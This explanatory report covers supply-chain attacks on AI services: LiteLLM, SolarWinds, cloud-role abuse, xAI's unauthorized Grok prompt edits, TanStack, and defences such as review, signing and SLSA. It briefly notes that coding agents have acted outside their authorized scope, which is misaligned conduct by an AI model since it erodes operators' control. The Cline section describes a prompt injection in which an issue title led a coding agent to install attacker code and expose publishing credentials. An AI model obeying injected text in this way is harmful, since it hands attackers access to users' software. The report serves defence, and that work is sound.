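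Neither OSV nor LiteLLM describes any change to prompts or replies, so the evidence supports only a large theft of credentials through serving software. The channel for further instructions could have delivered such a change later, so an operator who ran the malicious gateway still has to examine the affected machine.

Operators who installed LiteLLM 1.82.7 from PyPI and ran it as their gateway ran altered serving code, and their own reviewers would have had no reason to see the change. LiteLLM says its hosted service and its official container image, which used pinned dependencies, were unaffected. The LiteLLM incident is not a confirmed case of a stolen pipeline credential changing the production code of an AI developer's own service. Neither are the OpenAI incidents, since the company reported no alteration of its software.

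The number of victims is unclear. In August 2026, the threat intelligence vendor CloudSEK (2026) linked approximately 434,000 pipelines and more than 2,500 organizations to the incident. These figures are estimates of potential exposure, and CloudSEK warns that an organization's presence in its data does not prove a breach. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the dataset came from roughly 434,000 files that the attackers had captured, so the number may not be a count of separate pipelines.

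The timing is also in doubt. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that another vendor, SOCRadar, thinks most of these organizations lost their data earlier, probably through Trivy. SOCRadar (2026) says its analysis shows that exposure began before the releases reached PyPI, contrary to the original timeline. If that is right, much of the total measures damage from the Trivy scanner rather than the LiteLLM gateway.

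#### The same route at Linden

A token for Linden's private registry would let a thief write an image under an existing name, such as "gateway, version 41". Copies already running would not change, because the cluster identifies each image by its digest. But if the thief replaces the image between build and deployment, and the deploy job looks up the digest by name, the job will deploy the thief's image. A deploy job that receives the digest directly from the build job avoids this.

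Linden could also be harmed by a token stolen from another organization. If its gateway used LiteLLM without a pinned version, a build during those two and a half hours would have included the malicious release in an image, which Linden would then have deployed as usual. Quarantine by the registry is too slow to prevent this. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the same campaign reached telnyx, a telephony library, and PyPI took 3 hours and 42 minutes to quarantine the malicious upload, even with an automated system that acts on reports from trusted researchers.

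LiteLLM has since separated tests, scans and publishing into isolated environments. It has also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which accepts a short-lived token from an approved pipeline instead of a stored one. A thief who controls the GitHub account may still be able to start that pipeline, but the release would then be traceable to a pipeline run and a commit.

### Insertion during the build: SolarWinds

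The best-known attack on a build happened in 2020 at SolarWinds, a US company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Intruders placed malware on the machine that compiled Orion. The malware waited for a build to start, replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, and restored the original when the compiler had finished. The backdoor never appeared in Orion's source repository, whereas the Trivy attackers left an altered workflow in that project's repository.

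The security company CrowdStrike analysed the malware in January 2021 and found that it checked the original file's hash first, so that it would replace only the version the attackers had prepared for. If SolarWinds had edited the file in the meantime, a mismatched replacement might have caused a build error and led a developer to investigate. The attackers took this precaution because the build was otherwise a good place to hide. Engineers read source code and test finished programs, but few watch for changes to the compiler's input files during a build.

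SolarWinds then signed the altered updates with its own certificate and released them from March to June 2020. Customers who checked the signature would have found it valid, because SolarWinds itself had built and signed the software. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed one of the updates. The intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, used the backdoor against far fewer, and US officials later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network.

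An attack of this kind needs control of the build machine or of something the build reuses. Pipelines often cache the results of slow steps so that later runs can load them instead of repeating the work. If a job on an unreviewed branch can write to the cache that the release job reads, it can leave altered files there for the release job to use. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 TeamPCP's malware exploited misconfigured GitHub pipelines to poison such caches, and that it took OIDC tokens from runners' memory.

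Linden's gateway builds on a fresh virtual machine each time, so malware can't persist there until the next build as it did at SolarWinds. But suppose the company compiles its inference engine on its own machines, because the work needs special hardware and takes hours, and those machines keep their disks and caches between runs. An intruder with administrator access to one of them could change how the compiled engine selects tokens, and the repository would still match what Ben approved. A clean rebuild elsewhere could expose the difference if the build process always produces identical output from identical source, but many build processes don't.

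### Deployment through a cloud role: UNC6426

A thief who gains access to the cloud account can skip the registry and the build. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a 2025 breach that began with one developer's GitHub token and led to full administrator rights in the victim's AWS account in less than 72 hours. Google does not name the victim. It calls the attackers UNC6426, using a prefix it gives to groups it has not yet tied to a known organization.

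The token leaked through Nx, a popular set of tools for building JavaScript projects. On August 24, 2025, attackers put credential-stealing code into the Nx package. An employee of the victim company later opened a code editor with an Nx plugin, which updated itself and ran the malware. The malware took the employee's GitHub token and posted it in a public repository, where other criminals could find it. Someone used the token to enter the company's GitHub environment the same day.

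Two days after the theft, UNC6426 began exploring that environment with a tool that plants malicious pipelines to extract secrets. The tool obtained the credentials of a GitHub service account, which is an account meant for programs. On the third day, the group used this account to request temporary AWS credentials through the company's OIDC trust. AWS issued them because the trust policy allowed it.

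The role UNC6426 obtained was for deploying infrastructure from templates, but its permissions went well beyond that job. It could create new roles and set their permissions. The attackers deployed a template whose only purpose was to create a role with administrator rights, then took on that role. They read files in the company's storage, decrypted application keys, shut down production servers and databases, and made all of the company's internal repositories public. The company detected the intrusion three days after it began and soon removed the attackers.

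Google Cloud does not report that UNC6426 replaced any running software, but the attacker could have done so with its administrator rights. A quiet replacement might have taken longer to notice than the loss of production databases. The decisive mistake was allowing the pipeline's role to create other roles. Google recommends that a pipeline's role be able to update existing infrastructure but not create roles, and that owners set an alert for any pipeline account that grants administrator rights.

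Linden's deploy role can change only the cluster's settings, so a thief could not turn it into an administrator's role in the same way. The thief could still choose which image the cluster runs, such as one planted in the registry with another stolen token, or an old gateway version that Ben approved long ago and that has a known flaw. An investigator would have to match each entry in the cloud log to a pipeline run and its commit to find the unauthorized deployment.

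### A change to prompts, flags or settings at run time

Some changes need no new artifact. Linden keeps its system prompt and filter rules in the repository, but suppose its gateway also reads a few values from a settings store once a minute. An engineer on call can then switch off a faulty filter without waiting for a build. Many companies do this with feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off while it runs. The engineer can use the store to change the service for every customer in about a minute, and so can anyone who steals the engineer's credentials for it. If the store can also override the system prompt, the thief could make the kind of unauthorized edit that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in 2025.

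A thief who can change the cluster's settings has similar power. Google Cloud describes a 2025 attack on a cryptocurrency company, which it attributes with moderate confidence to UNC4899, a North Korean state-backed group. The attackers tricked a developer into downloading an archive, supposedly for an open-source project, and the developer moved it from a personal device to a work computer. From the work computer, the attackers reached the company's cloud account, probably through sessions that were already signed in.

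UNC4899 then edited the deployment settings in Kubernetes, software for running containers across a cluster, so that each newly started group of containers ran an extra command that downloaded a backdoor. Such an edit doesn't change the container image, so checking the image's digest would not reveal it. UNC4899 also changed the settings of the company's CI/CD platform so that the platform logged access tokens, including one for a highly privileged pipeline account. The attackers obtained this pipeline credential by first changing production settings.

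The attackers used that account to move through the cluster until they found a database password stored in a program's environment settings. They reset the passwords and two-factor codes of several valuable customer accounts and withdrew several million dollars in cryptocurrency. Google Cloud does not mention any AI service, but the same method would work against one. At Linden, an edited start-up setting could make an approved gateway image load a different system prompt without changing the registry, the repository or the image's digest.

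Whether a changed setting leaves a trace depends on how the settings store keeps its history. Kubernetes can log each request to change a setting, with the account that made it, but an operator has to turn on that logging and keep the records somewhere the intruder cannot reach. Simpler stores may hold only the current value. An intruder could then raise the filter's blocking threshold for an hour and set it back, and the only evidence might be the replies that customers received during that hour.

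## What code review and deployment approval check

A company can require a person's approval before a change enters the main branch, and again before a finished build goes into production. The LiteLLM attackers needed neither approval, because their publishing token let them upload directly to the registry. When an attacker does need approval, the outcome depends on what the approver checks and who is allowed to skip the step.

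### Review at merge

Linden's branch protection allows a merge only if another developer approves the change, the owners of any sensitive file agree, and the automated tests pass.

The first condition has a timing weakness. Suppose Ben approves Ana's change on Monday and she merges it on Tuesday. A thief with Ana's token could add a few lines in between, and Ben's approval might still count. A thief with only Ben's token could add a commit to Ana's waiting branch and then approve the whole request as Ben. The platform records a request that Ana opened and Ben approved, although Ana never saw the last commit. GitHub can cancel earlier approvals when new commits arrive and can require approval from someone other than the last person to add code, but the repository's owner has to switch on both settings.

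The second condition covers files where a bad change could do unusual damage. On GitHub, a file in the repository assigns owners to paths, and branch protection can require an owner's approval for any change to those paths. Linden names four engineers as owners of the workflows, the cloud trust policies, the system prompt and the filter rules. They also own the list of owners, because otherwise a thief could start by editing it. One owner's approval is enough, so each extra owner shortens the wait for a review but gives a thief another useful account to steal.

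The third condition is status checks, GitHub's term for tests and other automated results. A passing test shows that the code behaved as the test required. A single change can both add a fault and weaken the test that would have caught it. GitHub also counts a job as successful if a condition caused it to be skipped. Linden's four owners are therefore responsible for the test workflows too.

Ben also sees only part of what he approves. The review page shows him the changed lines. He has a fair chance of noticing something odd in thirty lines of gateway code, but an update to the list of exact package versions may run to thousands of lines, which few people read. New model weights appear only as a changed digest. Ben can't read weights, so he can only ask which training run produced them and whether the evaluation results are for weights with the same digest.

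### Approval at deployment

The second approval usually works through a protected environment, a deployment environment with approval or branch rules. When Linden's deploy job references the production environment, GitHub holds the job and withholds the environment's secrets until a listed approver agrees. Linden can also restrict the environment to jobs from the main branch, so that a workflow an attacker adds on another branch can't use it.

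Two default settings weaken the deployment approval requirement. The person who started a deployment can approve it unless the owner forbids self-approval, and administrators can bypass the requirement.

The approval hold also protects only the credentials that pass through it, so someone who takes on the deploy role by another path can use it without approval. Linden can narrow that gap by requiring the production environment's name in its cloud trust policy. GitHub includes that name in the OIDC token of any job that uses the environment, so the cloud provider can refuse tokens without it. A job then needs approval before it can get cloud access.

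These rules are based on an older principle, separation of duties, under which nobody can complete a sensitive task alone. The person who writes a change does not release it, and the person who sets the rules cannot write or release a change without a colleague. Small companies struggle with this because the same few people often write the code, run the cluster and administer the repository.

Requiring a person to approve each deployment adds limited protection. The request typically lists the commit, the branch and the person who started the job, and the approver mostly judges whether it is a good time to deploy. If a team deploys a dozen times a day, clicking "approve" soon becomes a habit. The approval step still helps when a request arrives at 3 a.m. and no one on the team remembers making it.

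Break-glass access is an emergency procedure that lets engineers fix urgent faults without waiting for normal approval, and it leaves a record for later review. At Linden, the engineer on call signs in with a hardware key and gives a reason. The system alerts several colleagues, ends the access after an hour and opens a task for someone else to review the next day. The alert matters more than the reason, because a thief using the engineer's account can also type a reason. A review the next day can undo a malicious change, but customers will already have received the altered replies.

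### What the approved commit leaves open

Ben approves a commit, but production runs a built artifact and its settings. The build downloads packages, follows action tags that someone may have moved, and may load files from a cache. The Trivy backdoor entered at this stage. The deployment approver usually doesn't catch changes made during the build, because a request labelled "gateway, version 41" looks the same whether the image came from Ben's commit or from a thief. A person could compare digests by hand, but an automatic check at deployment is more reliable.

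Settings can change after both code review and deployment approval. A July 2026 case shows how much such a change can alter, although xAI made this one itself. Its coding tool, Grok Build, had been sending users' entire code repositories, including their full history, to xAI's cloud storage. The Russian-language article *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026) recounts tests by a researcher known as Cereblab. For a 12 GB repository, the request to the model was about 192 KB, while the upload reached 5.1 GB. Turning off the option to help improve the model did not stop the uploads.

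A few hours after Cereblab published the findings, xAI's server began sending the tool two new settings, and the uploads stopped without users installing a new version. Users could not have known whether the tool would upload even if they had reviewed every line of the version on their machines, because xAI decided that on its server. Anyone able to change those settings could presumably have turned the uploads back on just as easily.

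### Who may skip the rules

Most companies exempt some people or some kinds of change from review for practical reasons. Someone with stolen credentials can use these exemptions too.

| Exemption | Why companies allow it | What a thief gains | A narrower arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Someone has to repair a broken rule or a stuck merge | One account that can merge or deploy alone | Apply the rules to administrators, and require a second one to change them |
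| Bots | Version updates are frequent and dull | A bot's token, or a malicious package that the bot merges by itself | Let bots propose changes but never approve them |
| Emergency changes | An outage costs money every minute | A way to skip approval by claiming an emergency | Short access, immediate alerts and a later review by someone else |
| Prompts treated as content | Writers and policy staff edit them, and the edits look harmless | Control over what the assistant says, with no build | Keep prompts under the same review as code, with named owners |

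An attacker can exploit the exemption for bots without stealing a credential. Many teams let one bot propose package updates and another merge them once the tests pass. If an attacker publishes a malicious version of a package, the two bots can bring it into the main branch within minutes, and the update will look ordinary in the history.

Of the changes exempt from review, prompt edits are the most specific to AI services. A company that requires a second person to approve changes to its payment code may let a product manager edit the system prompt alone through a web form.

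### xAI's prompt changes in February and May 2025

xAI has had two public failures of this kind. In February 2025, users of its Grok chatbot noticed a new line in the system prompt, which told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could find the line because xAI let users see the prompt. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports the explanation from Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder. He said an employee had pushed the change in the belief that it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

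Babuschkin said that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that "the system is working as it should". But by his account, a single employee could change the instructions of a public service, and the company learned of the problem from its users.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X, whatever the question. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about a baseball player's salary and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced in full, xAI said an unauthorized change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had reversed the change by the evening of May 15, according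 to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

This time xAI said it had a code review process for prompt changes and that someone had circumvented it, but did not explain how. The production system accepted a prompt that had not passed review, which means staff were supposed to follow the review process but the system did not require it.

Neither case involved a stolen credential, as far as anyone has disclosed. Babuschkin named an employee as the cause in February. The May statement was less direct, but it promised to stop xAI employees from changing the prompt without review. (Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee" when users asked, which is no evidence, since a chatbot has no knowledge of who edited its prompt.)

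#### Whether the promised measures lasted

xAI made three promises in May 2025: to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team for problems that automated systems missed.

The first test came within two months, on July 7, when an update to code that fed into the Grok bot restored a set of old instructions and the bot posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's finding that the update was live for 16 hours. xAI didn't describe this update as unauthorized. If a colleague reviewed it, they didn't notice that it would change the prompt, which is easy to miss when the instructions are stored separately from the code that loads them.

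The July failure also showed that the prompts xAI had promised to publish differed from the ones in production. xAI blamed wording that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, notes that this wording appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. He thought xAI should update the public copy automatically with each deployment, because the manual process was clearly inadequate.

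xAI did keep publishing for a while. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies from November of that year, credits xAI with regular releases and finds no transparency about system prompts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Then the updates seem to have stopped. In late September 2026, the GitHub page of xAI gave November 18, 2025 as the date of the last update to the prompt repository, although the company had updated several of its other repositories that August and September. It is possible that no prompt changed in ten months, but that seems unlikely for a product under active development. By late April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products.

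The public could verify only the publishing promise, which appears to have lapsed within about six months. xAI has not publicly described its new review rules, and the 16 hours in July suggest that the monitoring team, if it was already at work, either noticed late or lacked the authority to switch the bot off.

### How much protection a second person adds

A two-person approval rule would have stopped an employee acting alone, provided the production system enforced it. Its value against credential thieves depends on how likely a single thief is to hold two accounts that can satisfy the rule at the same time.

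Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 200 engineers and each independently has a 1% chance of having a credential stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is about 87% (1 − 0.99^200). If the company lets any engineer change production alone, it should expect a thief to gain that ability in most years.

Two thefts on the same day are far less likely. There are 19,900 possible pairs of engineers. For each pair, the chance that both have credentials stolen during the year is 0.01 × 0.01, and the chance that both thefts happen on the same day is 1 in 365. The product is about 0.5% a year. By this estimate, requiring a second approver reduces the risk from near certainty to about once in two centuries.

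That figure overstates how much protection the rule gives, because a thief doesn't need to steal both credentials on the same day. The first only needs to still work when the thief gets the second. The table uses the same assumptions, except that stolen credentials stay valid for longer.

| Event within one year | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one theft | 87% |
| Two thefts on the same day | 0.5% |
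| Two thefts within 30 days of each other | 23% |
| Two thefts within 90 days of each other | 42% |
| Two or more thefts at any time | 60% |

These figures are upper limits in one respect, since different criminals may hold the two credentials. But one buyer can collect both through the trade in stolen credentials. A second approver may therefore add little protection at a company whose tokens never expire, but it adds a lot if the company replaces tokens daily. Naming owners for sensitive files also helps. If the thief needs a token from one of four owners and another from any colleague, both within 30 days, the chance of success falls from 23% to about 1%.

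The calculation also assumes that thefts are independent, but a malicious package can steal many engineers' credentials at once. Suppose that this company's only risk is a malicious package that reaches 20 engineers' laptops on the same morning, one year in ten. Each engineer still has a 1% chance of theft per year. The chance of at least one theft falls from 87% to 10%, but the chance of two on the same day rises from 0.5% to 10%, because every such event gives the attacker 20 accounts at once.

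Engineers at one company tend to use the same tools, so thefts from more than one of them at once are to be expected. The TanStack malware, for example, reached two employees' devices at OpenAI. Named owners still help, because the attacker would hold an owner's account in only about a third of these events. Requiring a touch on a hardware key for each approval also helps, because a copied token alone can't supply the touch. Malware still running on Ben's laptop might wait for him to touch the key for another purpose, so a particularly sensitive approval is safer on a separate device.

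Public standards also include rules for two-person review. One example is the Source Track of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification that grades how well builds and source changes resist tampering. A company can follow such a rule and still have both approvers' laptops compromised by the same malicious package.

### AI agents as authors and reviewers

Two-person review also depends on two people being involved, but at some AI companies a model now writes most of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and although code volume is a poor measure of useful work, it does show how much code someone has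 to read.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Customers said that many proposed changes got "skims rather than deep reads". Anthropic has a reason to stress the problem, since the article announces its product for automated review. But commits have also risen across GitHub, from about one billion in all of 2025 to 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

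At Linden, Ben might set aside two hours a day for review. That gives him 24 minutes per change if he has five to read, but only three minutes if he has forty. The approval he records looks the same in either case, though a thief who hides a few lines in the gateway would have a better chance of getting them past him when he has forty changes to read.

Coding agents also make it less clear who counts as the author. Ana may ask an agent for a change, and the agent may open the request under its own account. If the platform then accepts Ana's approval as that of a second party, only one human has taken part. A thief with Ana's token could instruct the agent and approve the result as Ana, satisfying the rule with one stolen credential. Linden can avoid this by treating whoever started the agent as an author of the change.

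Agents can also help review large volumes of code. Anthropic runs its team of reviewing agents on nearly every proposed change. The Next Web reports that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. This is a useful addition to human review, since those bugs had all reached production. But the test covered accidental bugs, so it is weak evidence that the reviewer would catch a change whose author has worked to make it look innocent, perhaps by trying it on the same reviewer until it passed.

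A reviewing agent may also follow instructions that the attacker hid in the code, and two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same problems. Linden therefore treats an agent's review as another status check, which can block a merge but cannot replace a person's approval.

### The Cline case

Cline is an AI coding tool with more than five million users. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed how a stranger could have used an agent in Cline's pipeline to reach the credentials for publishing the product. Snyk, a security partner of Cline, gives a detailed account in *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

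On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which an agent based on Claude answered new issues, which are users' public bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue. The workflow copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands on the runner. Khan found that a title written as an instruction could get the agent to install code chosen by an attacker. The agent did so in every attempt he made on a copy of the repository.

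Cline gave the agent's job no publishing credentials, but the job shared a build cache with the workflow that released a new version each night. By poisoning that cache, an attacker could run code with access to the nightly job's publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish the main product, because the marketplaces tie a token to the publisher or the package.

None of these steps included a merge, so reviewers had nothing to reject. The last change a person could have stopped was the December 21 workflow. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to notice that strangers' text reached an agent that could run commands and, from a different file, that this apparently minor job shared a cache with the release job.

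Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1 and published it on February 9. Cline removed the agent's workflow within 30 minutes of publication and replaced its credentials, but it revoked the wrong npm token. On February 17 an unknown person used the token that still worked to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours. This version also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that is not malicious in itself. The Cline program inside the package was identical to the previous release, and Cline found no unauthorized versions of its editor extension. GitHub's advisory rates the incident as low severity.

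Snyk says the intruder exploited the flaw that Khan had found. If so, the token must have leaked before February 9, when Cline removed the workflow. Khan saw signs of tampering with the cache between January 31 and February 3, but nobody has established whether an attacker or another researcher caused them.

Cline has since stopped using the cache in its publishing workflows, and it publishes to npm with short-lived OIDC tokens. Snyk also advises giving an agent only the tools its task needs. An agent that sorts bug reports, for example, does not need to run commands. These limits are useful even without an attacker, because agents in developers' evaluations have sometimes acted outside their authorized scope.

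## Signing and build provenance

A digital signature lets Linden check who released its gateway image and whether anyone has changed it since. A signed build record can also link the image to a workflow, a builder and the commit that Ben approved. Both protect well against thieves who upload files straight to a registry, but much less well against those who get inside the build.

### How signing works

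Linden's build job runs the finished gateway image through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, the most common choice, produces a digest of 64 characters. The job then uses a private key to compute a signature from the digest and stores the signature next to the image in the registry.

To check the image, a program recomputes its digest and uses the matching public key to test whether the signature fits that digest. If a thief has changed the image, the digest differs and the test fails. The thief cannot produce a valid new signature without the private key.

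The checker has to get the public key from somewhere the thief cannot alter. If Linden kept the key in the registry beside the image, someone with a registry token could replace the image, the signature and the key together, and the signature check would still pass.

Anyone who copies a conventional signing key can sign malicious software for as long as the key's certificate remains valid, which is why OpenAI replaced its exposed certificates twice in the spring of 2026. Even if the key is never stolen, its owner can unknowingly sign malicious software, as SolarWinds did.

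### Sigstore and temporary identities

Sigstore, an open-source project that runs free public signing services, removes the need to store a signing key. To sign, Linden's build job creates a new key pair in memory and requests an OIDC token from GitHub, much as it does for cloud access. It then sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.

Fulcio checks GitHub's signature on the token, then issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity in the token, which is the release workflow on the main branch of Linden's repository. The certificate expires after about ten minutes. In that time the job signs the image's digest and submits a record of the signature to Rekor, Sigstore's public log. It then discards the private key.

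A customer may check the signature months later, after the certificate has expired, but the log entry shows that the job signed while the certificate was still valid. Sigstore's *Security model* describes a shared "trust root", from which the customer's software automatically fetches the keys it needs to check Fulcio's certificates and Rekor's entries. The software also has to compare the identity in the certificate with the one it expects, because anyone with a GitHub account can get a genuine Sigstore certificate for their own workflow.

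Rekor accepts new entries, but nobody, including a thief, can delete old ones. Linden can therefore search it for signatures made in its name that match no release. Because the log is public, each entry also reveals the names of the repository and the workflow. A company that wants to hide these names can run a private log, but outsiders then cannot search it for suspicious entries.

Signing with Sigstore leaves no long-lived key to steal. But malicious code inside the signing job can take the job's OIDC token and use it to produce a valid signature under that job's identity.

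### What a build record contains

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which builder made an artifact, from which source and by which workflow. The table lists the main fields in SLSA's recommended format and what Linden might expect to find in each for its gateway.

| Field | What Linden expects | What the check can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The digest of the image it is about to use | A genuine record attached to different contents |
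| Builder | GitHub's hosted runners | An image that a thief built elsewhere |
| Source | Linden's repository, main branch | A build from a copy or a side branch |
| Build type | A GitHub workflow | A record whose other fields mean something else |
| External parameters | The release workflow, with no unusual options | A build that someone started with altered options |
| Dependencies | The approved package versions | A changed package, if the list is complete |

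The verifier, which may be a registry, a customer's computer or a monitoring service, starts with its own list of trusted builders. It checks the signature against that list and the digest against the artifact, then compares the remaining fields with the values it expects. SLSA advises the verifier to reject any external parameter it does not recognize. Checking the dependencies is optional, and the dependency list may be incomplete.

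A thief with Ana's token could add a workflow on a side branch and build an altered gateway image there. The build platform would sign an accurate attestation, because it did build that image. A verifier that accepts any valid attestation would let the image through, but requiring builds to come from the main branch would block it. The attackers behind the LiteLLM uploads never used the project's release pipeline, so a strict policy could also have exposed those uploads if the project had published attestations and its customers had required them.

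To set the expected values, the verifier can accept a package's first version as it is and flag any later differences. This is easy but useless if the first version is malicious. The producer can instead publish the expected values, in which case SLSA recommends some protection against one person changing them alone, such as requiring two people to approve changes. In the Go programming language, a package's name is its repository's address, so the name identifies the expected source.

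### SLSA's levels for builds and source

A build record is only as trustworthy as the platform that produced it. SLSA's *Build* therefore grades builds at three levels.

| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of who built the artifact, how and from what | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit; anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Changes after the build |
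| 3 | A hardened platform that isolates builds and keeps signing secrets away from their steps | Changes during the build |

At Level 3, a build must not be able to read the platform's secrets, affect another build running at the same time, leave anything behind that influences a later build, or plant false entries in a cache that another build uses. The platform must also record any remote service through which someone could influence the build.

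These rules do not protect against a malicious administrator of the build platform. They also apply only to the artifact, so a Level 3 gateway may contain packages that meet no level. Linden's inference engine would not meet Level 3 because the company compiles it on machines that keep their disks and caches between runs.

SLSA's *Source*, the part of version 1.2 that deals with repositories, has four levels:

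- Level 1 requires a version control system, such as Git.
- Level 2 requires a continuous history that nobody can rewrite, and a signed record of who made each change, when, and under which rules.
- Level 3 requires the platform to enforce the owner's rules on protected branches without interruption.
- Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, including any edits made during the review.

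The Source Track's requirement for uninterrupted enforcement helps against a thief who uses a stolen administrator account to briefly suspend branch protection. After any gap, the platform must restart the rule's history from a new commit. A verifier that requires the rule can then reject the thief's commit.

Only humans count as trusted people at Level 4, so a coding agent's approval would not satisfy it. But an owner may permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as the bot that updates dependencies. SLSA defines such a robot as automation whose identity and code no single person can influence. An AI agent that reads text from strangers, as Cline's did, would be a poor candidate.

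### Signing model weights

Linden also loads weights and adapters, which often come from another team or company. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) offers a tool called Model Signing because the people who train a large model are usually not those who deploy it. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer announced the first full version in April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*.

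A large model usually consists of many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing tool computes a digest for each file and writes the paths and digests into a manifest. The developer signs the manifest, either through Sigstore or with a conventional key. According to the project's README, *model transparency*, the verifier checks that signature and then recomputes every file's digest. If a thief replaces a file in the registry, the new file's digest won't match the manifest.

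The signature covers the files as they were when signed. It doesn't show which data the developer trained on, whether someone poisoned that data, or whether the model passed its safety tests. HiddenLayer describes the format's specification as "building towards" traceable origins. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that is not a standard, Sharif notes that such signatures also don't cover a model's replies.

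The original signature also doesn't cover several ordinary changes. If Linden compresses the weights to save memory, it creates new files that it has to sign. An adapter loaded alongside correctly signed weights can change the model's behaviour, so it needs a signature too. A server that checks the files on disk may still load something else into memory.

Weights therefore have good signing tools but little that matches a software build record. Linden can at least add a signed statement that links the manifest's digest to a training run and a set of evaluation results. Ben could then confirm that the model he is approving is the one that was tested. The signing tools are also new. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package page for an October release, still classed the software as alpha.

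### The TanStack compromise

The malware that reached two OpenAI employees' devices in May 2026 came from packages with valid signatures and accurate build records. The attackers had not stolen a publishing token or changed the release workflow. TanStack's *Postmortem* describes three weaknesses that the attackers had to combine to publish the packages.

On May 10 the attackers copied a TanStack repository under an unrelated name so that a search for copies would miss it. The next morning they proposed a change to the original. This automatically started a workflow that measured the size of TanStack's packages. The workflow used GitHub's pull_request_target trigger, which gives a workflow the original repository's access even when a stranger's proposal starts it. TanStack's normal tests used a safer trigger and never ran, because no maintainer approved them.

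The size-measuring job had read-only permissions as a precaution, but these did not cover the build cache, because GitHub's runner saves cache files with a separate internal token. At 11:29 UTC the job saved a 1.1-gigabyte cache containing the attackers' files, under the name that the release workflow would later look for. Two minutes later the attackers removed all changes from their proposal, closed it and deleted the branch.

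The poisoned cache stayed unused for almost eight hours, until a maintainer merged an unrelated fix at about 19:15 and started the release workflow. The workflow restored the cache, and the attackers' code read the job's OIDC token from the runner's memory and used it to publish packages directly to npm. A second merge had the same result. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that 84 malicious versions were published in six minutes.

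Both runs failed because the attackers' code had broken the tests, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step. TanStack considers this lucky, since a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

TanStack had no alerts of its own and learned of the attack from outside researchers. It says they spotted the packages within 20 minutes, but its timeline lists the first public report at about 19:50, half an hour after the first release. Removing the packages took longer because the npm registry does not let owners withdraw a version that other packages depend on. TanStack could only mark the releases as deprecated and wait for npm's staff to remove them.

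The malware also spread by itself, searching for other packages that each victim could publish. SLSA's analysis counts more than 170 affected packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* lists a version of Mistral's Python library and a version of Guardrails AI, a tool for checking model outputs. Grafana Labs, a software company affected by the same attack, reports in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the intrusion stayed within its GitHub environment and did not reach its customers' production systems.

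### Why reports disagreed about the level

The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) quotes a StepSecurity researcher who said the malicious packages carried valid attestations at SLSA Build Level 3. Infosecurity Magazine repeated the claim. SLSA agrees that the attestations were cryptographically valid but puts the build at Level 2. npm's built-in provenance shows that a hosted platform ran the build and signed the record, but not that the platform isolated one build from another.

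The confusion is understandable because the signature alone does not show the SLSA level. Under SLSA's rules, the verifier checks the builder against its own list of builders and decides how far to trust it. GitHub can support Level 3 through a shared release workflow that individual developers do not write. Someone who knew this could easily have assumed that TanStack's release used such a workflow.

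A customer who required Level 3 and classified the builder correctly would have refused the malicious packages on May 11, but also every genuine TanStack release made in the same way. The requirement would have protected that customer only by ruling out npm's ordinary provenance altogether.

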